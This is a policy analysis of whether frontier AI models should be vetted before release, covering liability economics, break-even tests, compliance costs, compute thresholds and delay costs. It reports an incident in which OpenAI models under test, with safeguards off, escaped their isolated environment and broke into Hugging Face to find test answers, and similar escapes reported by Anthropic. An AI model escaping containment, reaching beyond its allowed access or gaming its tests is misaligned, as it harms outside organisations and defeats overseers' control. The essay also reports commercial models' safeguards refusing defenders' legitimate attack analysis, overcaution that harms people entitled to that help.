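The comparison with the internet assumes that developers can correct frontier AI after release about as well as they corrected websites and search results. This is a fair assumption for much of what AI companies ship. A new chatbot layout, or a small change to how the chatbot writes tables, is much like a change to Google's search rankings. But a new frontier model could do far more harm than a ranking change, and if its developer publishes the weights, nobody can withdraw it.

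### Whether a release can be undone

Supporters of vetting say a developer may lose control of a frontier model soon after releasing it. Opponents can reply that most leading American models, like Google Search, run on their developers' own servers, so developers can restrict or withdraw them quickly, as Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos.

Even a hosted release is hard to undo, though, because withdrawing the model can't reverse what people have already done with it and hurts customers who have come to depend on it.

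Other developers can also copy an ability without the weights. Anderljung and colleagues found that rivals commonly matched or improved on newly announced results within one or two years. For example, OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, and DeepMind appears to have had a stronger language model seven months later. In 2023 Stanford researchers spent less than $600 on an attempt to recreate ChatGPT by training Meta's LLaMA on answers from an OpenAI model. Thieves can also take a model before its release.

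Copying weakens the comparison with search, but it also limits what vetting can achieve. If rivals reproduce a dangerous ability within two years, holding back one model does little more than give defenders time to prepare. The comparison holds on reversibility for hosted products whose faults do limited damage, but not for open-weight models, because developers cannot withdraw them after release.

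### How large the worst harm could be

Opponents can point out that ordinary software already causes financial damage on the scale the FRONTIER Act treats as catastrophic. The CrowdStrike failure cost large American companies an estimated $5.4 billion, mostly in lost business, and few people then called for licences for security software.

The stronger argument for treating AI differently is that it could contribute to far greater harm than a faulty software update, which stops machines that technicians can restart. For example, someone could use an AI model to help make a biological weapon that kills people. An attacker using a model can also change methods when defenders respond, whereas a software fault stays the same while engineers work on it.

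Nobody has a good estimate of how likely such harm is. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman modeled the economics of AI adoption and assumed a 20% chance that AI would prove to have disastrous uses. They doubled the median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts, about 10%, to allow for lesser disasters. A survey of opinions is weak evidence, though there was no better way to estimate the risk from a technology that has not yet caused a catastrophe. The internet comparison is least reliable here, because we can learn little from thirty years of mostly repairable faults about a kind of harm that websites could not cause.

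### Who bears the harm

Google can improve search by watching its users because the person who gets a bad result is usually the one who suffers. Supporters of mandatory vetting say the worst AI harms would fall mainly on people who don't use the product.

The internet harmed outsiders too. CrowdStrike's customers were airlines, but its outage also stranded passengers, many of whom had never heard of the company. AI therefore differs from the internet in degree, and the difference depends on the type of fault. A lawyer who relies on a case that a chatbot invented can complain or switch to a competitor, but when a chatbot helps a criminal, the user is satisfied and the harm falls on someone else.

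In July 2026, OpenAI models harmed a company that was not using them. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, with some of their normal safeguards turned off, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet (OpenAI, 2026). The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. The damage was modest, but Hugging Face could not have avoided it by choosing a different supplier.

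### How soon faults appear

Users find faults that laboratories miss, as opponents of vetting argue and supporters such as Anderljung and colleagues concede. For example, users soon noticed when Google's AI suggested putting glue on pizza.

Some AI faults take much longer to appear. OpenAI's GPT-3 had been out for years and heavily used before a user discovered that the meaningless word "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. That fault was harmless, but dangerous abilities may take even longer to become known, because a criminal who discovers one has good reason to keep it secret.

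The Hugging Face breach gives mixed evidence on how quickly AI incidents are detected, since the victim noticed it before the developer did. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models were active in Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion that week and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, although the models had started out on its own network.

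Search is therefore a good guide to faults that annoy or mislead users, which are most of the faults in AI products, but not to faults that only an attacker would notice.

### How often developers release

Supporters point out that a frontier developer releases only a few major models a year, far fewer than the number of changes Google makes to search. Opponents reply that a loosely written law could also cover the constant smaller updates to AI products.

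Most of these updates resemble changes to a search engine. A developer might reword a chatbot's standing instructions, make it answer faster, or train it to apologise less. The developer can test the change on a few users and reverse it the same day.

However, the amount of engineering work in an update is a poor guide to its danger. An update that lets a chatbot run programs on other computers might take a week to build and add more danger than months of extra training. Anthropic's proposed test, which looks for material changes in dangerous abilities or safeguards, would cover such an update and exempt those without material changes.

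### When lawsuits are not enough

Since long before modern AI, economists have studied whether to check an activity in advance or make people pay for harm afterwards. Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School wrote two of the standard papers, which journals published in 1984. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983) compares the two methods on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for all the harm, how likely that party is to be sued, and what each method costs to run.

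The companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), models this mathematically. A company spends *x* on precautions, which lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *h*. Society does best when the company minimises *x + p(x)h*, the cost of precautions plus the expected harm. But a company with assets *y*, and a chance *q* of being sued after an accident, will minimise *x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*. It ignores harm it won't have to pay for, so it spends too little on precautions.

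Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI accident would do $100 billion of harm, the developer has $20 billion, and victims have a 50% chance of suing successfully. The developer expects to pay $10 billion after an accident, a tenth of the harm. A safeguard that lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point is worth $1 billion to society but only $100 million to the developer. If the safeguard costs $300 million, the developer has no financial reason to build it.

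A developer that could pay the full $100 billion would have a better incentive, but victims would still have to trace the harm to its model. That could be hard if a criminal had used several models, or one whose weights anyone could download. Shavell expected lawsuits to fail in the same way for some environmental and health risks, where the harm is widely spread or its source is uncertain.

In Shavell's model, the regulator can't see how risky each company is, so it sets one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous. If the developer knows more than the government about the risks, this supports Lyons, who prefers to rely on companies and courts. But for cyber and biological weapons, the government may hold classified information that the developer lacks.

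Shavell concludes that using regulation and lawsuits together is usually best. The regulatory standard can then be lower than it would be without lawsuits, because the threat of paying damages pushes riskier companies to do more than the minimum. Amodei's plan follows this approach by keeping developers liable even when they comply with every rule. In Shavell's model, though, lawsuits add nothing to regulation when companies would pay for only a small fraction of the harm.

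Later research supports both sides. Shavell (2012) showed that negligence law costs less to enforce because courts examine a company's conduct only after harm occurs, while a regulator also has to check companies that would never have hurt anyone. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that courts make mistakes, and that the fear of unpredictable lawsuits discourages companies from entering a market or innovating. Safety standards set in advance can reduce that fear and so increase activity. Schwartzstein and Shleifer think that meeting the standard should sometimes block lawsuits entirely and sometimes only reduce the penalty. A review that limited liability in this way could save a developer some legal costs, but the public would lose part of the protection that Shavell's combination provides.

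### Approval with the option to withdraw

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models how people keep learning about a product after its launch. In the model, a company pays for tests, and the evidence gradually changes the estimated chance that the product is good for society. It is best to abandon the product if that chance falls below a lower limit, launch it if the chance rises above an upper limit, and keep testing in between. After launch, use produces more evidence, and enough bad news should lead to withdrawal.

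An unregulated company in this model launches its product at once and never withdraws it, because it earns the same profit whether the product is good or bad. Real AI developers worry about their reputations and run tests, so the model exaggerates the problem. More usefully, Henry and colleagues find that an approval body's standard should never be stricter than the one society would choose if it ran the tests itself. When a good product brings large benefits that its maker can't charge for, the regulator should approve more readily and shield the maker from lawsuits, since otherwise companies will give up on worthwhile products too early.

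Frontier AI probably has large benefits of this kind, because other companies build on the models and researchers use them to make discoveries. That favours quick, undemanding approval. But in the theoretical model, a bad product does damage only while it stays on the market. An open-weight AI model can do damage as long as anyone has a copy, so it would need stronger evidence before launch than a hosted model with the same abilities.

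Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities that are costly to undo but whose important facts emerge only after they begin. They work out when a regulator should promise not to reopen its decision. Their main example is company mergers, but a business that has rebuilt its software around an approved model would also want to know whether an agency could later withdraw that approval.

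### When slower adoption makes sense

Acemoglu and Lensman ask how fast an economy should adopt a powerful technology that might turn out to be disastrous. In their model, each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If a disaster occurs, some industries can't switch back. The economists suggest that schools, for example, might be unable to give up language models even after learning that the models harm students.

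An industry should switch to a new technology once the yearly gain from switching exceeds the expected yearly loss from getting stuck with it. That loss is the chance that the technology is disastrous, times the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive, times the chance of being unable to switch back, times the total loss from being stuck. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with values of 20%, 5% and 50% for the first three, so at the start an industry should switch only if the yearly gain exceeds 0.5% of the total loss it risks.

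In the model, more industries should switch to the new technology as years pass without a disaster and people become more confident in it. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points a year to growth, and almost 60 if it adds 1.8. Adoption should be slower when progress is faster because the harm grows with the technology's power. Private companies adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage.

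These results support caution in general, but they depend on assumed damages of one to five times an industry's output. When the damage is smaller than the benefits, faster progress justifies faster adoption. The model also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology, while opponents of vetting believe that people learn mainly through use. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning but might also increase the risk.

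The model also does not show that a 60-day review is worthwhile. By its figures, 60 days without a disaster would lower the estimated chance that AI is disastrous from 20% to about 19.9%. Such a short wait provides almost no information, so a review's value has to come from what the testers find.

The policy Acemoglu and Lensman propose also differs from vetting a model. They would tax the new technology more heavily in industries where it could do the most harm, or keep it out of those industries until the risk had fallen. This could work for AI in schools or courts. It would not stop criminals, who would probably ignore a rule about permitted uses.

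### A break-even test

A simple inequality brings these considerations together. A review is worth its cost if:

*chance of a serious fault × share of faults caught and fixed × harm avoided > delay cost + compliance cost*

"Harm avoided" means only the harm that would have happened without the review. It excludes harm the developer would have stopped by withdrawing the product. The figures below are assumptions chosen to show how the test works.

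Suppose a faulty search change would do $1 million of harm before Google reversed it, and a review would catch 30% of faults but cost $500,000, nearly all of it from the delay. Even if the change were certain to be faulty, the review would prevent only $300,000 of harm on average, which is less than it would cost.

A frontier model might have a fault that would do $100 billion of harm. Suppose again that the review catches 30% of such faults, and that delay and compliance together cost $0.5 billion. The review is worth its cost if the chance of a serious fault is above 0.5 ÷ (0.3 × 100), or about 1.7%. Changing just one of these figures can change this threshold a great deal.

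| Assumption changed | Break-even chance of a serious fault |
|---|---|
| None | 1.7% |
| Harm of $10 billion | 16.7% |
| Harm of $1 trillion | 0.17% |
| Review catches 10% of faults | 5% |
| Review catches 60% of faults | 0.8% |
| Total cost of $0.1 billion | 0.3% |
| Total cost of $3 billion | 10% |

The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophe covers property damage starting at $1 billion. If the harm were only that large, the review would cost more than it saved at any probability. The calculation leaves out deaths, and including them might change that result.

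The test also gives different results for hosted and open-weight models. If quick withdrawal of a hosted model would prevent 80% of the $100 billion in harm, a review could avoid at most the remaining $20 billion, and the break-even chance would rise to 8.3%. It would stay at 1.7% for an open-weight model, which can't be withdrawn. If criminals could do half the harm with a foreign model anyway, the break-even chance would double from 1.7% to 3.3%.

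A 1.7% chance per release means that six releases a year carry roughly a 10% chance of at least one $100 billion disaster. Many opponents of vetting would find that implausible, and no released model is known to have caused harm on that scale. But the record so far isn't enough to rule out a risk that high, because even if the chance were 1.7% each time, 50 releases would pass without a disaster about 43% of the time. The record also comes from models less capable than the newer ones.

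False alarms would add to the cost side of the inequality. If testers often demanded changes to harmless models, developers would lose sales and customers would get less useful products. A review might also have benefits that the inequality omits, such as leading developers to test more carefully before submitting a model.

### When a check at release comes too late

The break-even test assumes that the harm begins after release, but the Hugging Face breach happened during development. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the breach mainly to an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI never intended to release the research model and deactivated it after the incident. Gottheimer's bill would give the NSA access to a model before its initial release, so the agency might never have seen this one.

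Other developers have had similar accidents. Twenty-six House members from both parties formed an AI safety caucus in November, citing the breach and a later warning from Anthropic that its own models had escaped test environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

The breach also complicates the case against vetting. Correction after release depends on customers finding faults and switching to competitors, but the research model had no customers. Still, the two companies contained the damage without a regulator. OpenAI also tightened security on its research systems and accepted that this would slow its work, so a company can choose to accept delays for safety when the danger is obvious.

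Mandatory vetting could add to this risk, because testers often have to turn off a model's safeguards to find out how dangerous it is, as OpenAI did. A law that required more such tests would create more chances for a model to escape, including from government laboratories. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, said in Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026) that both developers and government evaluators still lacked the means to contain, monitor and disclose such escapes.

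Rules aimed at development would address the problem more directly. Lawmakers could set security standards for dangerous tests, require companies to report escapes promptly, or place outside evaluators inside the companies, as Amodei suggests. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would cover a model in internal use, but the Secretary of Commerce would first have to know the model existed. None of these measures would make customers wait for a finished product, though strict test security would slow some research.

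It is also unclear how much controlling only the newest models would help. Matt Suiche, an engineer at the AI company Tolmo, told Geo News that his firm's agents had already achieved similar results without the latest models. If he is right, reviewing only frontier models would leave much of this danger in place.

Safeguards can make a model less useful to the people they are meant to protect, as Hugging Face found when it responded to the attack. Its staff first tried to use leading commercial models to analyse records of the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers and finished the work in hours rather than the usual days. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder, said that defenders need access to such tools "within hours or even minutes". If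 reviewers made developers tighten these safeguards without arranging quick access for defenders, a model could pass its safety review and still be of no help to a company under attack.

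## What compliance would cost, and who would pay

In the break-even example, delay and compliance together cost $0.5 billion. Compliance would probably be a small part of that for a large developer. The available estimates range from tens of thousands of dollars a year for filing reports to about €1.4 million per model for testing and documentation. These estimates leave out some expensive items, and costs that are minor for a large developer could put a small one out of business.

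### What a developer would pay for

A developer under review would need staff to test the model for dangerous abilities and write up the results. Lawyers would work out what the law required, and other employees would keep records showing that the company had followed its own procedures. Outside evaluators would charge fees, and the developer's engineers would spend time helping them use the model.

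Tests also need computing power, because a model may have to attempt the same long hacking exercise many times. In one week of July 2026, 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). This figure gives a sense of scale, but it isn't a compliance cost, because Anthropic chose to do the work and the share included general safety research as well as evaluation. If a developer spent $3 billion a year on research computing, 6% of it on safety, a law that increased the safety work by a tenth would add $18 million a year.

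The cost of secure access is harder to estimate. Government testers would need a way to use an unreleased model without exposing its weights to thieves. Common Dreams reports that Amodei wants to place evaluators with "employee-like access" inside companies. The developer would have to screen and equip them and protect its trade secrets.

If a review found a danger, the developer might also have to change the model. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), two legal scholars separate administrative costs, such as paperwork, from the substantive costs of redesigning a product. Substantive costs can be large. O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimate that quality-control rules account for 23% of the cost of concrete and 41% of the cost of steel in nuclear power plants. Estimates for AI mostly cover administrative costs.

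### Estimates for frontier models

The most detailed estimate comes from The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted stricter rules for large models in the EU's AI Act. In December 2023, it estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft, the most demanding version then under negotiation. The draft required tests involving independent experts, technical documents and a quality management system (written procedures for keeping a product up to standard), but not government approval.

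The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) assumed that a model trained with 10²⁴ computing operations would need five extra employees for three months, paid San Francisco salaries. Each tenfold increase in computing would lengthen their work by a third. It also assumed that outside experts would charge $3,000 a day, and that 90% of the largest models would fail their first outside evaluation and need a second.

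| Computing used in training | Internal tests | Outside evaluation | Documents and quality system | Total | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | €0.36m | €0.10m | €0.36m | €0.82m | 1.34% |
| GPT-4 (about 2 × 10²⁵) | €0.51m | €0.16m | €0.36m | €1.03m | 0.22% |
| 10²⁶ operations | €0.64m | €0.41m | €0.36m | €1.41m | 0.07% |

The shares look low partly because "investment" includes all the hardware, such as 25,000 chips for GPT-4, which the developer can reuse for later models. Compliance is a larger share of the cost of a single training run. O'Keefe and Frazier put a run of 10²⁶ operations at roughly $100 million in 2023 prices, so compliance would have added about 1.5%. At the same price per operation, a run of 10²⁴ operations would have cost about $1 million, and compliance would have nearly doubled that.

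The Future Society also left out the safety testing that companies already did, which is reasonable when estimating the extra cost of a law. Its figures don't separately account for computing power, secure facilities or changes to a model that fails. Adding $18 million of computing, as in the example above, would make the total more than ten times larger.

A US government estimate covers much less work. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule, which never took effect, requiring companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations to report every quarter on their plans, security and safety test results. The department expected the reporting to take 5,000 hours a year for all the companies together, and estimated that between zero and 15 companies were large enough to be covered (Federal Register, 2024).

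In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025), who works at AEI, divided the 5,000 hours among 15 companies, or 333 each. At $100.61 an hour, a lawyers' wage that California used in another estimate, that would be about $33,500 per company. Several industry groups told the government that 5,000 hours was far too low. Rinehart then asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer, and their estimates for the first year ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. Even the highest would cost only about $115,000 at the same wage.

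Chatbots' guesses are weak evidence, but there are better reasons to distrust official estimates of paperwork. Rinehart cites a 2018 Government Accountability Office review, which found that agencies often relied on individual analysts' judgment and had understated one burden by as much as $270 million. The proposed rule also required developers only to report their tests, so any system that makes them run new ones would cost at least as much.

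Few public estimates exist of the cost of complying with California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, but the two laws require much the same safety plans, model reports and notices of serious incidents. New York requires the notices within 72 hours and California within 15 days, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). A company that prepares for the shorter deadline can meet both, so complying with the second law should cost much less than complying with the first.

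### The 17% figure

Opponents of AI rules have sometimes cited a much higher figure. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, where Castro works, wrote that the AI Act would add 17% to all spending on AI and cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. The 17% came from a study for the European Commission by the think tank CEPS and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone.

CEPS objected to this use of its work. Its *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) explained that the 17% applied only to "high-risk" systems, such as software that decides who gets into a university, and only to companies that were not already doing any of the required work. The study assumed that about 10% of AI systems would be high-risk. If those systems also received 10% of AI investment, the average cost would be at most 1.7% of total AI investment, or about €3 billion on the Center for Data Innovation's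 method.

Ben Mueller, who wrote the Center's paper, had already said that the debate depended on what share of systems the law would treat as high-risk. His figure also included the cost of a quality management system. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that Commission staff said counting this cost would be "misleading" because most companies making AI already had such a system.

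CEPS put the cost of a new quality system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. That is a serious expense for a small business. Intellera's *The AI Act* (2022) gives the example of a company with 150 employees and an annual AI research and development budget of €3.4 million, which would spend 6% to 10% of that budget on setting up the system. According to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, the German AI Association, an industry body, later gave figures on a similar scale, with €300,000 a year for operation and more than €200,000 for certification.

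All these figures are for finished applications in sensitive fields. They are little help in estimating what it would cost to vet a frontier model, but they show how much a rule can burden the small companies it covers.

### Who pays the testers

Donors now pay for some of the outside testing of frontier models. The nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) takes no fees from the companies it examines, though they give it free use of their models. METR's review of Anthropic's progress in the autumn of 2026 drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and staff interviews, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Donations could hardly fund regular reviews of every large developer.

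The Great American AI Act (GAAIA), a draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June before introducing the FRONTIER Act, would make developers pay. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor every six months, and CAISI's director could order extra audits. Two audits a year would cost about €0.8 million at The Future Society's price for the strictest outside evaluation. That price assumes only 30 days of expert work per evaluation, and auditing a whole company could easily take longer.

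Taxpayers would pay for supervision. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, but Congress would still have to provide the money. Besides reviewing models, CAISI would have to write standards and monitor progress in AI. If it spent half the money on reviews and examined 20 models a year, it would have $2.5 million for each. Under Gottheimer's bill, the NSA would test the models, so funding for CAISI would not pay for those reviews.

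AI could reduce some of these costs. O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI systems to run many safety tests, write reports and notify regulators of incidents. They suggest that lawmakers could delay a law from taking effect until AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. This would help small companies most, but dangerous abilities might arrive before the cheap compliance tools. Automation also can't shorten a waiting period set by law, and some tests need people.

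### The same bill for large and small developers

Lyons's argument that vetting favours large companies depends on fixed costs, which ICLE also calls a barrier to entry for smaller firms. The table shows two hypothetical annual compliance costs as a share of a developer's total spending. The $2 million figure is close to The Future Society's estimate for one large model, while the $20 million figure allows for more computing power and security.

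| Developer's annual spending | Bill of $2 million | Bill of $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| $100 million | 2% | 20% |
| $5 million | 40% | 400% |

The largest developer could pass the whole cost on without customers noticing. If its revenue were also $5 billion, a $20 million bill would add eight cents to a $20 monthly subscription. The start-up could not comply, and the mid-sized company might have to cut some of its research.

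The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, shows what can happen when a rule covers small companies as well as large ones. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a working paper by Rebecca Janssen and three other economists, which found that the law drove about a third of available apps out of the Google Play store and eventually reduced consumers' benefit from the app market by about a third. The paper also found that the number of new apps fell by half in the months after the law took effect. Nobody can tell in advance which new apps will become popular, so some of the missing ones would probably have been very useful.

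The law required no approval before release, so the extra work and legal risk were enough to cause these losses. A vetting rule that covered every AI product could do similar damage. The comparison is much weaker for a rule limited to frontier developers. Many app makers earn little or nothing from an app and will abandon it over a small expense, but a company that has spent $100 million training a model will not abandon it to avoid spending another $2 million.

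The total cost to the economy also depends on how many companies are covered. Rinehart describes a California privacy rule whose risk assessments would cost a business $6,768 in the first year, by the state's estimate. If all 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law had to do one, the total would be $354 million. Fifteen frontier developers paying $20 million each would pay less, $300 million in total.

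### Where to set the coverage threshold

Supporters of vetting try to exempt small companies by setting coverage thresholds, but these thresholds vary widely between proposals. The proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which CNA reported in May 2026, would cover fewer kinds of company than the privacy law but more than Anthropic's framework.

| Proposal or law | Computing used to train a model | Size of the company |
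|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | More than 10²⁵ operations | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion in AI research |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | No separate limit | $100 million a year on computing for frontier training, or $500 million in AI revenue |
| Great American AI Act draft | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over $50 million in revenue, with further duties for large developers |
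| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | No minimum for basic duties, with further duties for large developers |

Anthropic's framework would exempt both the $100 million developer and the start-up in the example. The proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation would also exempt the start-up, and it would exempt the $100 million developer unless that company spent its entire budget on computing. Only the second proposal would cover a challenger that spends $150 million a year on training and has few customers. A $20 million compliance bill would equal 13% of that challenger's computing budget.

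If the thresholds are high, vetting would do little to protect large companies from start-ups, and could give exempt start-ups a small advantage. It could still protect the leading companies from those that have grown just large enough to be covered. A newly covered company would face the full cost of compliance at once, and might delay a larger training run to avoid it. Congress could reduce this burden by requiring only a simple report from newly covered companies at first and adding audits as they grow.

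### Why computing power is a poor guide

A computing threshold is attractive because a developer can measure how much computing a model uses before anyone has tested it. Caputo (2025) explains that, for several years, more computing also predicted more ability fairly well, and the need for scarce chips and energy let regulators see who was building large models. Newer methods have weakened the link between computing and ability.

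On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of these models had advanced the frontier, so a rule with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have missed models it was meant to cover. It might still have covered the largest. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that Kaplan's statement does not rule out that Mythos and Fable used more.

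Kaplan also gave examples of models whose ability rose with little change in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predicted text almost equally well, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general index of ability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either but scored 137, below o3, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

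Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would catch more capable models but also more small developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported that Sacks objected to that figure on 30 November. He said that leading models used roughly 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times more, and that the rule would favour rich laboratories. Kaplan's disclosure, two days after the article, shows that the gap is much smaller for many leading models. In October Sacks had warned that Anthropic's draft bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His worry is fair for a limit based on computing alone, because computing gets cheaper every year, but the revenue and spending conditions in Anthropic's June framework would prevent this if the final law kept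 them.

IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Anthropic had supported a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs as a starting point in SB 53 and has proposed 10²⁵ since June. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he thinks it trains models more efficiently than its competitors. The change would bring more of Anthropic's models under the rules, though the company could also afford the cost more easily than a smaller competitor.

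Regulators would also have to decide what computing to count. A developer could report a lower total by leaving out failed runs, or the computing another model used to produce its training data. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes common standards for this. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using the amount of computing only as a first filter, to decide which models deserve a closer look, and combining it with other measures as the technology changes. Misclassifying a model would then do little harm, because a harmless model above the threshold would need only a notice and some quick tests, and a test of abilities could catch a dangerous one below it.

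### Open-weight developers

Reviews would be harder for developers that publish their models' weights. These developers have to do all their safety work before release, and testers would need to find out what a model could do after someone removed its safeguards or taught it new skills. This takes more staff and computing power, and the developer often earns less from the model because others can use it for free.

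The law would also have to specify who pays for vetting when someone other than the original developer changes a model. If the developer were responsible for every later version, it would face a cost it could neither predict nor control, and many developers would stop publishing weights. If whoever changed the model were responsible, a small company could have to go through a review meant for frontier developers. Suppose a start-up takes an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and uses another 10²² to adapt it to legal documents. The start-up has done about 0.03% of the training, but if the law counts all the computation used to train the model, its version is above Anthropic's computing threshold, although the framework's money test would exempt the start-up.

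Counting only the new computing would also exempt the start-up, but someone could then add a dangerous skill to a powerful open model without reaching the threshold. Anthropic's test for material changes in dangerous abilities would avoid both problems, but small companies would need a cheap way to apply it.

Revenue thresholds have the opposite fault. A developer that gives its model away may have little AI revenue even if the model is among the most capable, so a $500 million threshold could exempt the releases that are hardest to correct. The alternative tests in both proposals, $1 billion in research spending or $100 million in computing spending, would cover a rich company that publishes its weights but miss a developer that built a dangerous model cheaply.

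## What a delay of weeks or months costs

Waiting for approval could cost a large developer far more than complying with the rules, because a one-month delay could hold back hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. The public's loss depends on whether the wait only postpones each model or also slows work on the next one.

### A fixed lag or slower progress

Suppose every new model waits 30 days for a review while its developer keeps working. The public then gets each model 30 days later, but the lag doesn't grow, because the models improve as quickly as before.

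A delay does more harm if the developer has to learn from each release before it can finish the next model, because each wait then holds up every later model. Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, described both possibilities in a June 2026 post reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Aaron Levie on current implicit AI regulation*. Models might arrive less often but in bigger steps, with AI ending up at the same point, or progress might depend on the small steps and slow down without them.

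The table compares these cases using invented figures. It assumes that each model takes a developer 120 days of full-speed work and then waits 30 days.

| Work on the next model during the wait | Time between releases | How far behind the public is after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Continues at full speed | 120 days | 30 days |
| Continues at 80% of full speed | 126 days | 75 days |
| Stops until release | 150 days | 219 days |

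Frontier developers are probably closer to the top row than the bottom. They start work on new models while the current ones are still on sale, and their staff can use a finished model internally during a review. They can also learn from a small group of outside users. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says OpenAI used a limited preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 partly to find out whether its safeguards interfered with legitimate work. But a few organisations won't discover everything that millions of users would, so some loss of speed is likely.

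A long enough wait would also make progress more disruptive. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* argues that societies adapt best when AI improves gradually, and warns of chaos if regulators held back several generations of models and then released them. This is a good argument against an open-ended block, but a 30-day wait in the example above would never hold back more than one model at a time.

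### Which rules cause which kind of delay

A review adds little or no delay if it runs alongside the developer's own tests. For example, if a developer's final safety tests take 45 days and it gives the government access on day 15, a 30-day review would finish on the same day as those tests. But officials would be examining an unfinished model, and might have to repeat some tests if the developer changed its safeguards before launch.

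If the agency has a deadline, a developer knows the latest possible launch date, so it can reserve computing capacity and tell customers when to expect the model. But the deadline is of little use unless the developer can go ahead when the agency misses it, as in Gottheimer's bill. Even then, officials who are short of time may attach cautious conditions that take extra time to meet.

Repeat reviews of modified models are the most likely to slow progress itself, because developers often need to see how one correction works before they can design the next. Ten such corrections at ten days each take 100 days. If each also needs a 30-day review, they take 400 days. Exempting small updates would avoid most of this added time and leave only the fixed delay on major models.

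### What a wait would cost a large developer

A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, roughly OpenAI's reported level in late November 2026, would bring in another $5 billion a year, or $13.7 million a day, if a new model raised its revenue by 10%. A 30-day wait would defer about $400 million in sales, and a 60-day wait about $800 million.

Whether the developer recovers that money depends on when the next model comes out. Suppose the new model would stay on sale for a year. If its replacement is also 30 days late, the developer still gets a full year of sales, but a month later than planned. At a 10% yearly cost of capital, that delay costs it about $41 million. If the replacement arrives on time, the new model is on sale for 30 fewer days and the developer loses the whole $0.4 billion in revenue. Its profit would fall by less, because it wouldn't have to pay for the computing power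 to serve those sales.

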